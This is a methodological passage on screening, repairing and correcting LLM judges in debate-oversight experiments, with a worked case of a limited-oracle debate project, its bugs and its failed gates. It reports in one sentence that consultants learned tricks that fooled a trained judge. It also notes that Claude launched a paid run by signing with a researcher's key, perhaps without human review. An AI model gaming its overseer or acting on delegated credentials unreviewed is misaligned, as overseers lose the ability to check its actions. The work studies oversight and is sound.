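When a judge fails a screening test, the experimenter can exclude it, try to repair it, or keep its verdicts and correct the results for its known faults. Each choice changes what the results describe.

| Response | When it is right | What the result then describes |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | The fault is serious, repairs don't work, and other candidates remain | The judges that passed |
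| Repair | The cause is a poor prompt, a bad setting or random error | The judge together with its repair |
| Correction | The judge is only a measuring tool, and its error rates are known in every condition | An estimate of what an accurate judge would have found |

### What exclusion does to the result

Excluding a judge before the main experiment doesn't bias the results of the remaining judges. Unlike dropping unparseable verdicts, it can't leave easier debates in one condition than in another. But the results then apply only to the judges that passed, and their average may differ from the average of all the candidates.

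The average shifts if the faults that the tests screen for go together with the effect under study. Suppose a limited oracle raises the error rate by 2 points for three judges that pass and by 8 points for three that fail, perhaps because judges that lose track of long transcripts are also easier to mislead. The six judges average 5 points, but the survivors average only 2. In general:

shift in the average = share excluded × (survivors' average − excluded judges' average)

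In this example the shift is 0.5 × (2 − 8) = −3 points. An experimenter who reported a rise of 2 points for "weak judges" would leave out the half that fell by 8 points.

The number of judges that pass screening also limits what the experiment can show. A fixed-effects analysis tests whether the oracle harmed these particular judges, and running more debates makes the result more precise. A random-effects analysis treats the judges as a sample from a wider group, such as all models of similar ability, and estimates the average effect across that group. More debates help much less here, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between judges.

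Carro and colleagues tested five commercial judges, whose changes in accuracy had a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, although part of that was chance. If judges in general vary this much, a 95% interval for the group's average change extends about 6 points either way with two judges, 5 with three and 2 with twenty, even with unlimited debates.

An experimenter with two judges also has to estimate the variation between judges from two numbers. If the effects are 3 and 5 points, the standard 95% confidence interval for the mean effect runs from about −9 to 17 points. Candidates aren't a random sample of models either, since experimenters choose ones that are cheap and easy to use. Results from two or three judges that pass screening can therefore support a statement such as "the oracle harmed both judges we tested", but not one about weak judges in general.

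The experimenter can show readers how much exclusion matters by also running the excluded judges through the main experiment and reporting their results beside the main ones. If both groups show a similar effect, the choice of pass marks hardly matters. If they don't, the experimenter has also found that the effect depends on the kind of judge.

Results from excluded judges should still be reported, but not averaged into the main result. If a judge guesses in most debates, a result of "no effect" is not evidence about the oracle, yet a careless reader might take it as evidence that the oracle is harmless. The experimenter can label each result with the test that the judge failed. For a judge with many unparseable verdicts, the worst-case range shows the uncertainty better than a single figure.

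A more serious risk is that the experimenter will see the excluded results, prefer them and find a reason to include them in the main result. Preregistering which judges count prevents this.

### Prompts, examples and repeated votes

Repair is worth trying first when the fault comes from the experiment's settings. A higher length limit or a better parser can fix unparseable verdicts without changing how the judge weighs arguments.

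Improving the judgments themselves is harder. Khan and colleagues put sample debates with their correct answers into the judge's prompt. Two to four examples raised the accuracy of GPT-4-Turbo, which was already a good judge, by about 6 points, but any number of examples made GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, worse.

They also asked GPT-4-Turbo for several verdicts on each debate and took the majority. Three votes raised accuracy after debate by 4 percentage points, which removed about 19% of the errors. More votes brought no further gain. In consultancy, voting lowered accuracy by up to half a percentage point.

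Some arithmetic suggests why. If a judge is right with probability p each time it reads a particular debate, the majority of three independent votes is right with probability:

p²(3 − 2p)

If a judge's verdict has an 80% chance of being right, the majority of three independent verdicts is right 90% of the time, but if that chance is 40%, the majority is right only 35% of the time. Voting therefore makes the judge's usual answer more likely, whether or not it is right. In consultancy, a judge that usually believes the consultant will do so even more often after a vote, including when the consultant is wrong.

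Voting can't remove side bias, because a judge that favours slot A will usually favour it in all three votes. The experimenter still has to swap the sides. At temperature zero, the votes will be nearly identical, so the extra readings add little.

Repairing the judge by using three votes in both conditions also increases debate's measured advantage over consultancy, by 4 to 4.5 points in this experiment, although the speeches are the same. The plan therefore has to specify the number of votes, like any other feature of the judge.

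### Training a judge

A more thorough repair is to train the judge on past verdicts. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) needed a judge whose confidence could serve as a reward for training debaters. They found open models too error-prone. Standard GPT-4-Turbo was more accurate, but its stated probabilities were overconfident, and it sided with the consultant 72% of the time.

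That second fault limits how accurate a judge can be in consultancy. The consultant is right in half of the cases, so a judge that agrees with it 72% of the time must accept at least 44% of its wrong answers. The judge's accuracy is therefore at most 78%, which it reaches only if it accepts every right answer. Debate would then look better than consultancy partly because the judge agrees with the consultant too often.

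Arnesen and colleagues trained GPT-4-Turbo on human judges' verdicts and confidence ratings for 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts. In both formats, the trained judge was more accurate and its confidence more closely matched how often it was right. It scored 77% after debate and 68% after consultancy, a gap of 9 points. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, which used the same kind of story questions and an untrained model judge, the scores were 76% and 54%, a gap of 22 points. The debaters and the form of consultancy also differed, so training the judge may explain only part of the difference between the gaps.

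About 10% of the human verdicts used to train this judge were wrong, so it learned to imitate people's mistakes too. Khan and colleagues instead trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 examples labelled with the correct answers, which raised its accuracy to about the level of Claude 2.1. Training it to imitate people's written reasoning made it worse. Training on correct answers may produce a more accurate judge, but training on human verdicts is better when the judge has to stand in for a person.

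A tuned judge may no longer resemble the weak overseer it represents. It may have seen hundreds of debates of the kind it will judge, while a person supervising an advanced system may have seen none. One test of whether a repair is acceptable is whether the real overseer could have the same help. Majority voting among three judges and practice on old debates pass this test, because people can do both. Training on correct answers fails it when the overseer will face questions that no one can answer.

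Arnesen and colleagues also checked whether their debaters and consultants had learned to persuade only the trained judge. They had an untrained GPT-4o judge the same speeches and compared win rates under the two judges. The correlation was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. The trained judge therefore ranked debaters much as an untrained model would, but consultants seem to have learned tricks that worked mainly on the trained judge.

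A repaired judge is a new candidate, so it has to pass the screening tests again on fresh debates. Researchers should report its scores from before and after the repair.

### Subtracting the order effect

Correction leaves the judge unchanged and adjusts the numbers calculated from its verdicts. Side bias is the simplest problem to correct. The log-odds model of Zhang and colleagues can do this because it separates a judge's preference for an answer from its preference for a position. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to several judges at once, with a number, b, for each judge's preference for the answer shown first.

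Cai and colleagues point out that subtracting b gives a different result from averaging the two orders. For example, the judge from the section on side bias is right 95% of the time when the correct answer is in slot A and 65% when it is in slot B, which are log-odds of 2.94 and 0.62. Subtracting b leaves their midpoint, 1.78, or an accuracy of 86%, whereas the two accuracies average 80%.

The 86% figure depends on the model, which in this simple form assumes that all debates are equally difficult. The earlier mixture model, in which the judge decides by position in 30% of debates and by content in the rest, gave 93% for the same judge's accuracy on content. Both models fit the two accuracies perfectly. The mirrored accuracy of 80% requires neither model's assumptions, so it is the better main result, and a corrected figure is at most a supplement.

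A single number per judge also can't describe a bias that changes direction from one debate to the next, because b may then be close to zero and the correction will have almost no effect. Zhang and colleagues' proof assumes that position is the judge's only bias. If a judge also disliked angry speeches, the correction would treat that dislike as a preference for the calmer side's answer.

They tested the method on 1,000 artificial comparisons with biases they had set themselves, and it recovered those biases accurately. This is evidence that the calculation works when its assumptions hold, but it doesn't show that real judges meet those assumptions. Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 real judges, each judging in both orders. Their method also uses a small number of human comparisons, because a judge with no order effect can still disagree with people.

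### Correcting for known error rates

The Rogan-Gladen correction accounts for all of a judge's errors, whatever their cause. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Applied to a judge that approves or rejects solutions, it estimates the share that are right.

The correction rearranges the earlier formula for a judge's approval rate. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows, solving it for the true share of right solutions gives:

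share right = (approval rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator is Youden's J. The experimenter estimates sensitivity and specificity from a sample of solutions that people have labelled.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 as their example. Suppose it approves 66% of 1,000 solutions:

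share right = (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 60%

This judge's raw approval rate was 6 points too high. It would be correct only if exactly 75% of the solutions were right, and too low if more were.

The correction adds a lot of uncertainty. With 100 solutions labelled right and 100 labelled wrong, the 95% interval for the corrected share runs from about 50% to 70%. The raw rate has a narrower interval, from 63% to 69%, but it doesn't include the true value. Collecting unlimited verdicts from the judge would narrow the corrected interval only to about 52% to 68%, because the labelled sample is too small.

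Having people label 200 randomly chosen solutions, without using the judge, would have given a narrower interval of about 53% to 67%. Lee and colleagues derived a condition that a judge must meet before the corrected estimate can be more precise than using the same human labels directly. A judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must reach about 85% on both. None of the seven judges they tested on votes about chatbot answers met the general condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier set.

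The correction becomes unreliable when J is small, because the formula divides by J. If J is 0.1, an error of 1 percentage point in the approval rate becomes an error of 10 points in the result. Small samples can also produce impossible values. If the judge in the example had approved only 25% of solutions, the estimated share of correct solutions would be −8%.

The correction also fails when the experimenter measures the error rates in one condition and uses them in another. Lee and colleagues show that it still works if the labelled sample has a different share of correct solutions from the data being corrected, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In debate experiments, these often change between conditions. On the code problems discussed earlier, Qwen3.5-35B's specificity was 38% after consultancy and 67% after debate. It approved 79% of solutions after debate.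 Correcting that figure with the error rates from debate gives about 74%, the true share of correct solutions, but using the rates from consultancy gives only about 50%.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a case where shared error rates made a wrong result much worse. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions, and Mistral Large judged the answers. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate.

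| Method | Gemma's estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one set of error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Using separate error rates for the two models avoided the confident mistake but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ starts from the share of right answers in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts, giving them less weight when the judge is poor. Its estimates therefore worsen less sharply as the judge gets worse, but it still overstated Gemma's lead here.

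Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the two values, with confidence intervals. A clear difference is a reason not to share error rates between the models. Sharing them can still mislead when there is no clear difference. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference included zero, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a false lead of 8.9 points.

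This correction is not useful in most debate experiments, because they measure the judge's errors. If debate raises the judge's specificity from 38% to 67%, that increase is the result, and correcting for the judge's errors in both conditions would remove it. The correction suits models used for supporting tasks, such as grading debaters' free-form answers or estimating how often a solver is right during training.

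### Why a panel may not help

Carro and colleagues tested whether several imperfect judges can together make one good judge, using panels of three and seven. The prompt gave each judge a general belief about the topic. This belief was true for some members and false for others, and one group outnumbered the other by one. After reading the debate, the panel either voted or discussed the question.

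| Method | Members | Final accuracy, three judges | Final accuracy, seven judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Claude Sonnet 4 only | 53.8% | 56.3% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | Claude Sonnet 4 only | 55.3% | 62.1% |
| Discussion | Claude Sonnet 4 only | 50.0% | 48.1% |
| Discussion until consensus | Claude Sonnet 4 only | 44.0% | Not tested |
| Discussion | Several models | 63.1% | 64.3% |

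No form of voting made panels significantly more accurate than they were before the debate. Panels of seven mostly scored slightly higher than panels of three, but no difference was significant. Requiring a consensus made three-judge panels significantly worse. Members in the minority switched to the majority view more than half the time, and in the Claude-only panels without a consensus rule, minority members who were right switched more often than those who were wrong.

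Discussion did help in one case, mixed panels of seven, where accuracy rose from 58.3% after the debate to 64.3% after the discussion (p = .006). But accuracy had been 61.3% before the debate, so the net gain was only 3 points. The panel members also had different invented personalities, so the benefit may not come from using different models. Carro and colleagues didn't test voting in mixed panels, the method an experimenter would be most likely to use.

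These results are a harsh test of voting because most judges in half of the panels held a false belief, and Claude Sonnet 4 rarely gave up such a belief after a debate. In those panels, the vote usually preserved the error. Panels of ordinary judges may do better, but only if the judges make different errors.

Suppose each judge is right in 80% of debates. If their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of seven 97%. If the judges all give the same verdict in half of the debates and judge independently in the rest, the figures fall to 85% and 88%, and adding more such judges could never raise accuracy above 90%. Repeated votes from a single model probably share even more errors, which may be why Khan and colleagues saw no gain beyond three votes.

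The screening debates can show whether a panel of judges is worth paying for. If two judges are each wrong in 20% of debates and their errors are independent, both would be wrong in 4% of debates. If both are instead wrong in 15%, they mostly fail on the same debates, and using both will correct few mistakes.

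## A worked case: screening judges in a limited-oracle debate experiment

The debates about the Keth Blockade come from a small project that lasted most of 2026. Joey Marcellino ran the pilot, and he and Jack Maiorino then extended it with a $10,000 grant. They wanted to know whether letting a judge check a few facts can make its verdicts worse. They published their results and their mistakes, which included a side-bias gate that couldn't detect side bias.

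### The pilot

*Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* describes a pilot in which two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each of 106 questions three times, producing 318 transcripts. The judges were the same 70B model and Llama 3 8B. Another copy of the 70B model served as the oracle.

| Oracle budget | 70B judge's error | 8B judge's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
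| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 (39 debates only) | 0% | Not tested |

Two oracle questions raised each judge's error rate by 7.5 percentage points, but the odds of an error rose more than fivefold for the 70B judge and by a factor of only about 1.5 for the 8B judge.

Marcellino didn't screen the judges, and both had problems that screening could have revealed. The 70B judge made only about six errors without the oracle, so the experiment could hardly have shown that an oracle helps. The 8B judge exceeded its maximum input whenever it tried to ask many questions, so the table has no result for it with a budget of 20. The 70B judge's perfect score at that budget is weak evidence that a large budget repairs the damage, since zero errors in 39 debates is compatible with a true error rate of about 7%.

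Marcellino read the debates that a judge got right without the oracle and wrong with it. In about 60% of the 70B judge's cases, the judge asked about a true or roughly true statement by the honest debater, and the oracle replied that it was false. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that an organisation had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not a dispute, so the oracle should have replied "not addressed", but it replied "no".

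### Two bugs in the oracle

*Testing failure modes of debate style AI control schemes* reports that the researchers audited the pilot's code in July and found two serious bugs. The program had turned every "not addressed" into "no" and garbled nearly all of the judges' questions before sending them to the oracle. The reply about the penalty, which had seemed to show that the oracle was badly designed, was probably miscoded.

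The three usual screening tests would not have found these bugs if run with an oracle budget of zero, because the judge never uses the oracle in that condition. The judge cannot tell a false "no" from a true one. An experimenter can catch such bugs by querying the oracle with statements whose answers are known and comparing its replies with what the judge receives.

The researchers withdrew their explanation of the harm and had judges read the same 318 transcripts again under six conditions. These included a corrected oracle, a deliberate replay of the bugs, and a placebo that gave the judge extra turns but no information. The 11,330 verdicts cost $182.

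Asking the corrected oracle a few questions raised error by 3.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 5.9), compared with 7.2 points (4.6 to 10.2) in a reanalysis of the pilot. The replay suggested that the bugs had caused about half of the original effect. In the pilot, error had appeared to fall again at larger budgets, but it did not with the corrected oracle.

The placebo raised error by 1.6 points, almost half as much as the corrected oracle did. Some of the harm may therefore come from the longer conversation, regardless of the oracle's replies. When the researchers instead showed the judge the same questions and replies in a neutral table in a fresh conversation, much of the harm disappeared.

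Screening judges by no-oracle error can't show how they will handle several more turns, because in that test they read a debate and answer at once. To isolate the effect of the oracle's information, an experimenter should compare the oracle condition with a placebo that has the same number of turns.

The researchers had also set a gate for continuing the project, which required an effect of at least 4 points. The estimate was 3.4 points and its interval included 4, so they recorded the result as indeterminate. Another gate, on how much of the effect the bugs explained, was triggered by a margin of 0.01 points. An amendment they had fixed before seeing the relevant data allowed a smaller follow-up than they had first proposed.

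In the pilot, each debater knew the opponent's case in advance. Rejudging the old transcripts couldn't correct this fault, so the follow-up, Phase 2, needed new debates.

### A side-bias gate that could not work

Phase 2 used four judges from four model families: GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma-4-31B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. The two debaters were Llama-3.3-70B, which was also a judge, and Qwen3.7-Plus, which came from the same family as the Qwen judge.

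The plan called for a canary, a small trial run on questions that the main analysis would not use. The researchers would use it to check side bias, unparseable verdicts, the reliability of the companies running the models, and the cost. Any failure would stop the project before the main spending. The researchers listed these checks in their public updates but didn't give the pass marks for side bias or unparseable verdicts, so readers can't judge how strict those two checks were.

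The main run finished on 11 August and produced 22,140 judgments for $173. Two oracle questions raised error by 3.9 points (2.2 to 5.7, p = .0006 after correcting for the number of tests). The researchers described this as a preregistered, mirrored result from judges that had passed every gate.

Ten days later, they withdrew that description. While running the canary for the next phase, they had found that their program never swapped the sides. Each judge had read every debate twice with the correct answer in the same slot both times.

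The side-bias gate's result was therefore not evidence for or against side bias. The correct answer stayed in the same position in the original and supposedly mirrored readings, so a judge that always chose A would be equally accurate in both. A gate that compares the two accuracies would find no bias in that judge. Any differences between the readings would come from random changes in a judge's verdicts.

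Leaving the slots unswapped didn't save any money, because the researchers had already paid for two readings of each debate. The duplicate readings could measure a judge's consistency but not its preference for a slot.

### Reanalysing the verdicts by side

The program had at least varied the correct answer's slot between debates. Each of the 246 units in the analysis averaged the results of one run of a question over judges and debaters. The correct answer was in slot A in 128 units and in slot B in 118, so the researchers could calculate the oracle's effect separately for each slot, although they were comparing partly different debates.

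They fixed the method and the rule for interpreting it before calculating any result by side.

| Slot of the correct answer | Rise in error with two oracle questions (points) |
|---|---|
| A | +1.44 |
| B | +7.68 |
| Equal weight to each | +4.56 (2.89 to 6.25) |

The measured harm would have been small if every correct answer had been in A, and almost 8 points if every correct answer had been in B. The average harm is still clearly above zero, so side bias alone is unlikely to have produced the main result.

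The oracle may also have changed the judges' side bias. Accuracy fell by 1.44 points when the correct answer was in slot A and by 7.68 points when it was in slot B. Half the difference is 3.12 points, so s moved towards A by about 0.03. If the judges had no side bias without the oracle, they would have had a slight preference for A with it. However, the debates in the two slots weren't the same, and 19 questions appeared with the correct answer in only one slot, so some of the gap could come from the questions.

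The researchers call the reanalysis post hoc because they designed it after seeing the main result. They also warn that its interval doesn't include the uncertainty about how the judges would have answered with the sides exchanged. Further analysis of the same verdicts can't supply those answers.

The rise in error also appeared under valid-only scoring, which leaves out unparseable verdicts. A secondary comparison tested how much the way the judge received the evidence mattered, and its result was less robust. It showed an effect under strict scoring but was inconclusive under valid-only scoring, so some of the extra errors may have been replies without a readable choice. Every judgment in the planned run was complete, but complete judgments could still include unparseable verdicts.

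### What the two headline figures measure

The researchers asked for criticism of the reanalysis. Satoshi Kawasaki, a commenter on the project's page, checked the code and the stored results. Kawasaki found no arithmetic error but pointed out that 3.9 and 4.56 are estimates of different quantities.

The original figure, 3.94 before rounding, weights each of the 246 units equally. The reanalysis averages the runs of each question within a slot, then weights the three fictional worlds equally, and then the two slots equally. A world with few questions therefore counts for more in the reanalysis than in the original figure.

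Most of the difference between the figures comes from these other weights. Weighting the results for A and B by the actual split of 128 to 118 gives an average of 4.43 instead of 4.56, so the uneven split explains only about 0.1 of the 0.6-point difference. A reader who saw the effect grow from 3.9 to 4.56 might wrongly conclude that side bias had been hiding part of it.

Neither figure is the mirrored effect that the researchers had planned to measure, but Kawasaki showed how far that effect could be from the original one. For each unit, the mirrored effect is the average of the effect in the slot that the program used and the effect in the other slot. If these two never differ by more than K points, their average can't differ from the observed effect by more than half of K:

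3.94 − K/2 ≤ mirrored effect ≤ 3.94 + K/2

The mirrored effect could be zero only if K were at least 7.9 points. If we also allow for chance, a K of about 4.5 points would be enough for the 95% interval to reach zero.

A K of 7.9 isn't implausible for individual debates, since the average effects in A and B differed by more than 6 points. But in both kinds of debate, the effect would have to be larger in the slot that the program used. A general tendency for the oracle to do more harm when the correct answer is in B wouldn't be enough, because the two slots were almost equally common and the errors would nearly cancel. If the program assigned the slots at random, this pattern would be an unlikely coincidence. The evidence that two oracle questions did some harm in Phase 2 is therefore fairly good, but the size of the harm is less certain than the published intervals suggest.

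### Seven candidates and two judges

Phase 3 reused the 492 debates from Phase 2, with oracle budgets of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8. Screening reduced seven candidate judges to two, Qwen3.8 and Llama-3.3-70B. The plan was for 9,840 judgments, enough for each judge to read every debate twice at each budget.

Before the results came in, the researchers decided to average the two judges equally and not to draw conclusions about how the effect changes with a judge's ability or size. This was the right decision with so few judges. The updates don't list which gate each of the other five candidates failed, so readers can't tell whether screening removed judges that an oracle would have harmed more.

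Both remaining judges also came from the same model families as the debaters, and Llama-3.3-70B was again the same model as one of the debaters. The gates tested judges one at a time, so they couldn't prevent this overlap. Requiring at least one judge from an unrelated family would have prevented it.

Maiorino was away when the main run was ready. Claude launched it under written instructions and signed the authorisation with Maiorino's key. This is listed in the project's record as delegated approval, with no claim that Maiorino reviewed it, so it is possible that no person checked the final authorisation before spending began.

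Phase 3 finished in September. One oracle question raised error by 3.8 points (1.8 to 5.8). Error rose by 5.3 points for Qwen3.8 (2.5 to 8.2) and by 2.3 points for Llama, but the increase for Llama was not distinguishable from zero.

These results don't establish that the judges differ. If their errors are independent, the interval for the 3-point difference runs from about −1 to 7. The larger estimate is also for Qwen3.8, a much bigger and newer model than Llama-3.3-70B, so Phase 3 doesn't support the idea that an oracle mainly harms weak judges.

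### Judges that were too accurate

The final phase used new fictional worlds and some of the strongest models of late 2026. Its canary failed because the judges were too accurate. Their no-oracle error was below 10%, and the researchers had planned to stop in that case.

The researchers twice wrote harder questions, but the judges' no-oracle error stayed low. The remaining mistakes came from ambiguous questions, where a judge may be marked wrong for choosing an answer that a reasonable person would accept. Adding more of these questions would have raised no-oracle error above 10% without making the judges any more suitable, so screening judges by this error rate also requires checking the answer key.

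The researchers then changed the debaters so that Claude Sonnet 5.5 defended the right answer against a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.1. *Testing failure modes of debate style AI control schemes* openly describes this as continuing after a stop, not as passing the original gate.

The main run had 1,070 questions and seven judges: three versions of GPT-5.6, three Claude models and Qwen3.8. Claude Opus 5.5 was the oracle.

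| What the judges had | Average error |
|---|---|
| Debate, no oracle questions | 4.34% |
| Debate, one oracle question | 5.11% |
| Debate, two oracle questions | 4.55% |
| Debate, six oracle questions | 4.29% |
| Debate and the description of the world | 2.41% |
| The description alone | 0.59% |

One question raised error by 0.77 points (0.43 to 1.10), and six of the seven judges made more errors. The researchers couldn't establish any effect for two questions or for six. The interval for one question excludes a rise of 1.5 points, which they had decided in advance would be worth detecting.

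Changing the debaters didn't solve the problem that had stopped the canary, because average no-oracle error was still well below 10%. More than two thirds of the no-oracle errors came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which was wrong on 21% of questions. The other six judges were wrong on between 0.2% and 2.9%. A minimum error rate of 10% for each judge would have admitted only Haiku.

Haiku's 21% is within the 10% to 25% range suggested earlier, but that alone doesn't make it a good judge. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the order of two summaries affected most of Haiku's verdicts. That experiment used a different task and reply format, so Haiku may have had little side bias in these debates. But without a side-bias figure from these debates, readers can't tell how many of its errors came from position.

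The case also raises a question about the minimum baseline error, because a judge that makes few errors still has plenty of room to get worse. The pilot's 70B judge did get worse, though partly because of the bugs. With thousands of verdicts, an experimenter can detect a small rise from a low baseline, as happened in the final phase. The minimum is still useful if very low error means the debates are one-sided, since one oracle reply will seldom change an easy verdict. But an experimenter looking only for harm can justify a lower minimum than one who also wants to measure a benefit.

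The final result has another weakness. A filter model was supposed to block questions that simply asked the oracle for the right answer. It failed an accuracy check, so the researchers audited 840 judging sessions before calculating any results. About one in ten of the questions that got through broke this rule or may have.

They had also specified a worst-case calculation in advance. It showed that the rise for one oracle question would disappear if improper questions had changed the verdict in about 0.25% of sessions, or about 19 of the 7,490 verdicts in each condition. If every judge asked its one question, roughly 750 sessions contained a doubtful question, and only one in 40 of those questions would need to have changed the verdict. Asking for the answer outright should usually help a judge, so the faulty filter may have hidden some harm instead of creating it. Maiorino fairly calls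 the rise suggestive.

### Why the effect shrank

| Stage | Debates | Oracle questions | Rise in error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, reanalysed | Pilot | A few | 7.2 | 4.6 to 10.2 |
| Rerun without the bugs | Pilot | A few | 3.4 | 1.3 to 5.9 |
| Phase 2 | New | Two | 3.9 | 2.2 to 5.7 |
| Phase 3 | From Phase 2 | One | 3.8 | 1.8 to 5.8 |
| Final phase | New, in new worlds | One | 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.1 |

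The three middle estimates agree closely, but they aren't all independent, because Phases 2 and 3 used the same debates and Llama-3.3-70B was a judge in both.

Maiorino concludes that a small oracle budget can hurt a judge, but that the harm is small for strong judges and appeared mostly in weaker ones. The low error rates in the final phase fit this reading. But the worlds, the debaters, the oracle and most of the judges all changed between Phase 3 and the final phase, and any of these changes could have reduced the effect. The larger estimate for Qwen3.8 in Phase 3 also counts against this reading. Reporting results separately for Haiku and the six stronger judges on the same debates would be a better test. As of November 2026, the researchers had not published the full report, code and data.

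### What each gate caught and missed

| Check | What it caught | What it missed or couldn't catch |
|---|---|---|
| Side bias | Nothing in Phase 2 | Any preference for a slot, because the readings weren't mirrored |
| Unparseable verdicts | No failure that the updates describe | A secondary result that depended on the scoring rule |
| No-oracle error | Judges that were too accurate in the final phase | Faults in the oracle, and the effect of extra turns |
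| Canary before Phase 3 | The missing exchange of sides | The same fault in Phase 2, which had already finished |
| Accuracy of the question filter | Improper questions reaching the oracle | Whether those questions changed any verdicts |

The researchers' program had worse faults than the judges did. A screening test can't reveal a bad judge if the program doesn't present the debates as planned, so the experimenter has to check the test before using it.

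One way to test the gates is to run artificial judges, each a few lines of code, through the whole procedure. A judge that always answers A must fail the side-bias gate. One that returns an empty reply every tenth time must fail the gate for unparseable verdicts, and one that has the answer key must fail the gate that sets a minimum no-oracle error. In Phase 2, the judge that always answers A would have passed a gate that compared the two readings. That result could have alerted the researchers to the missing exchange before they paid for any verdicts.

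Artificial judges would have exposed the miscoded oracle replies only if their verdicts depended on those replies. The experimenter can add a judge that asks the oracle about a statement missing from the text and chooses A only if the oracle replies "not addressed". In the pilot, that judge would never have chosen A.
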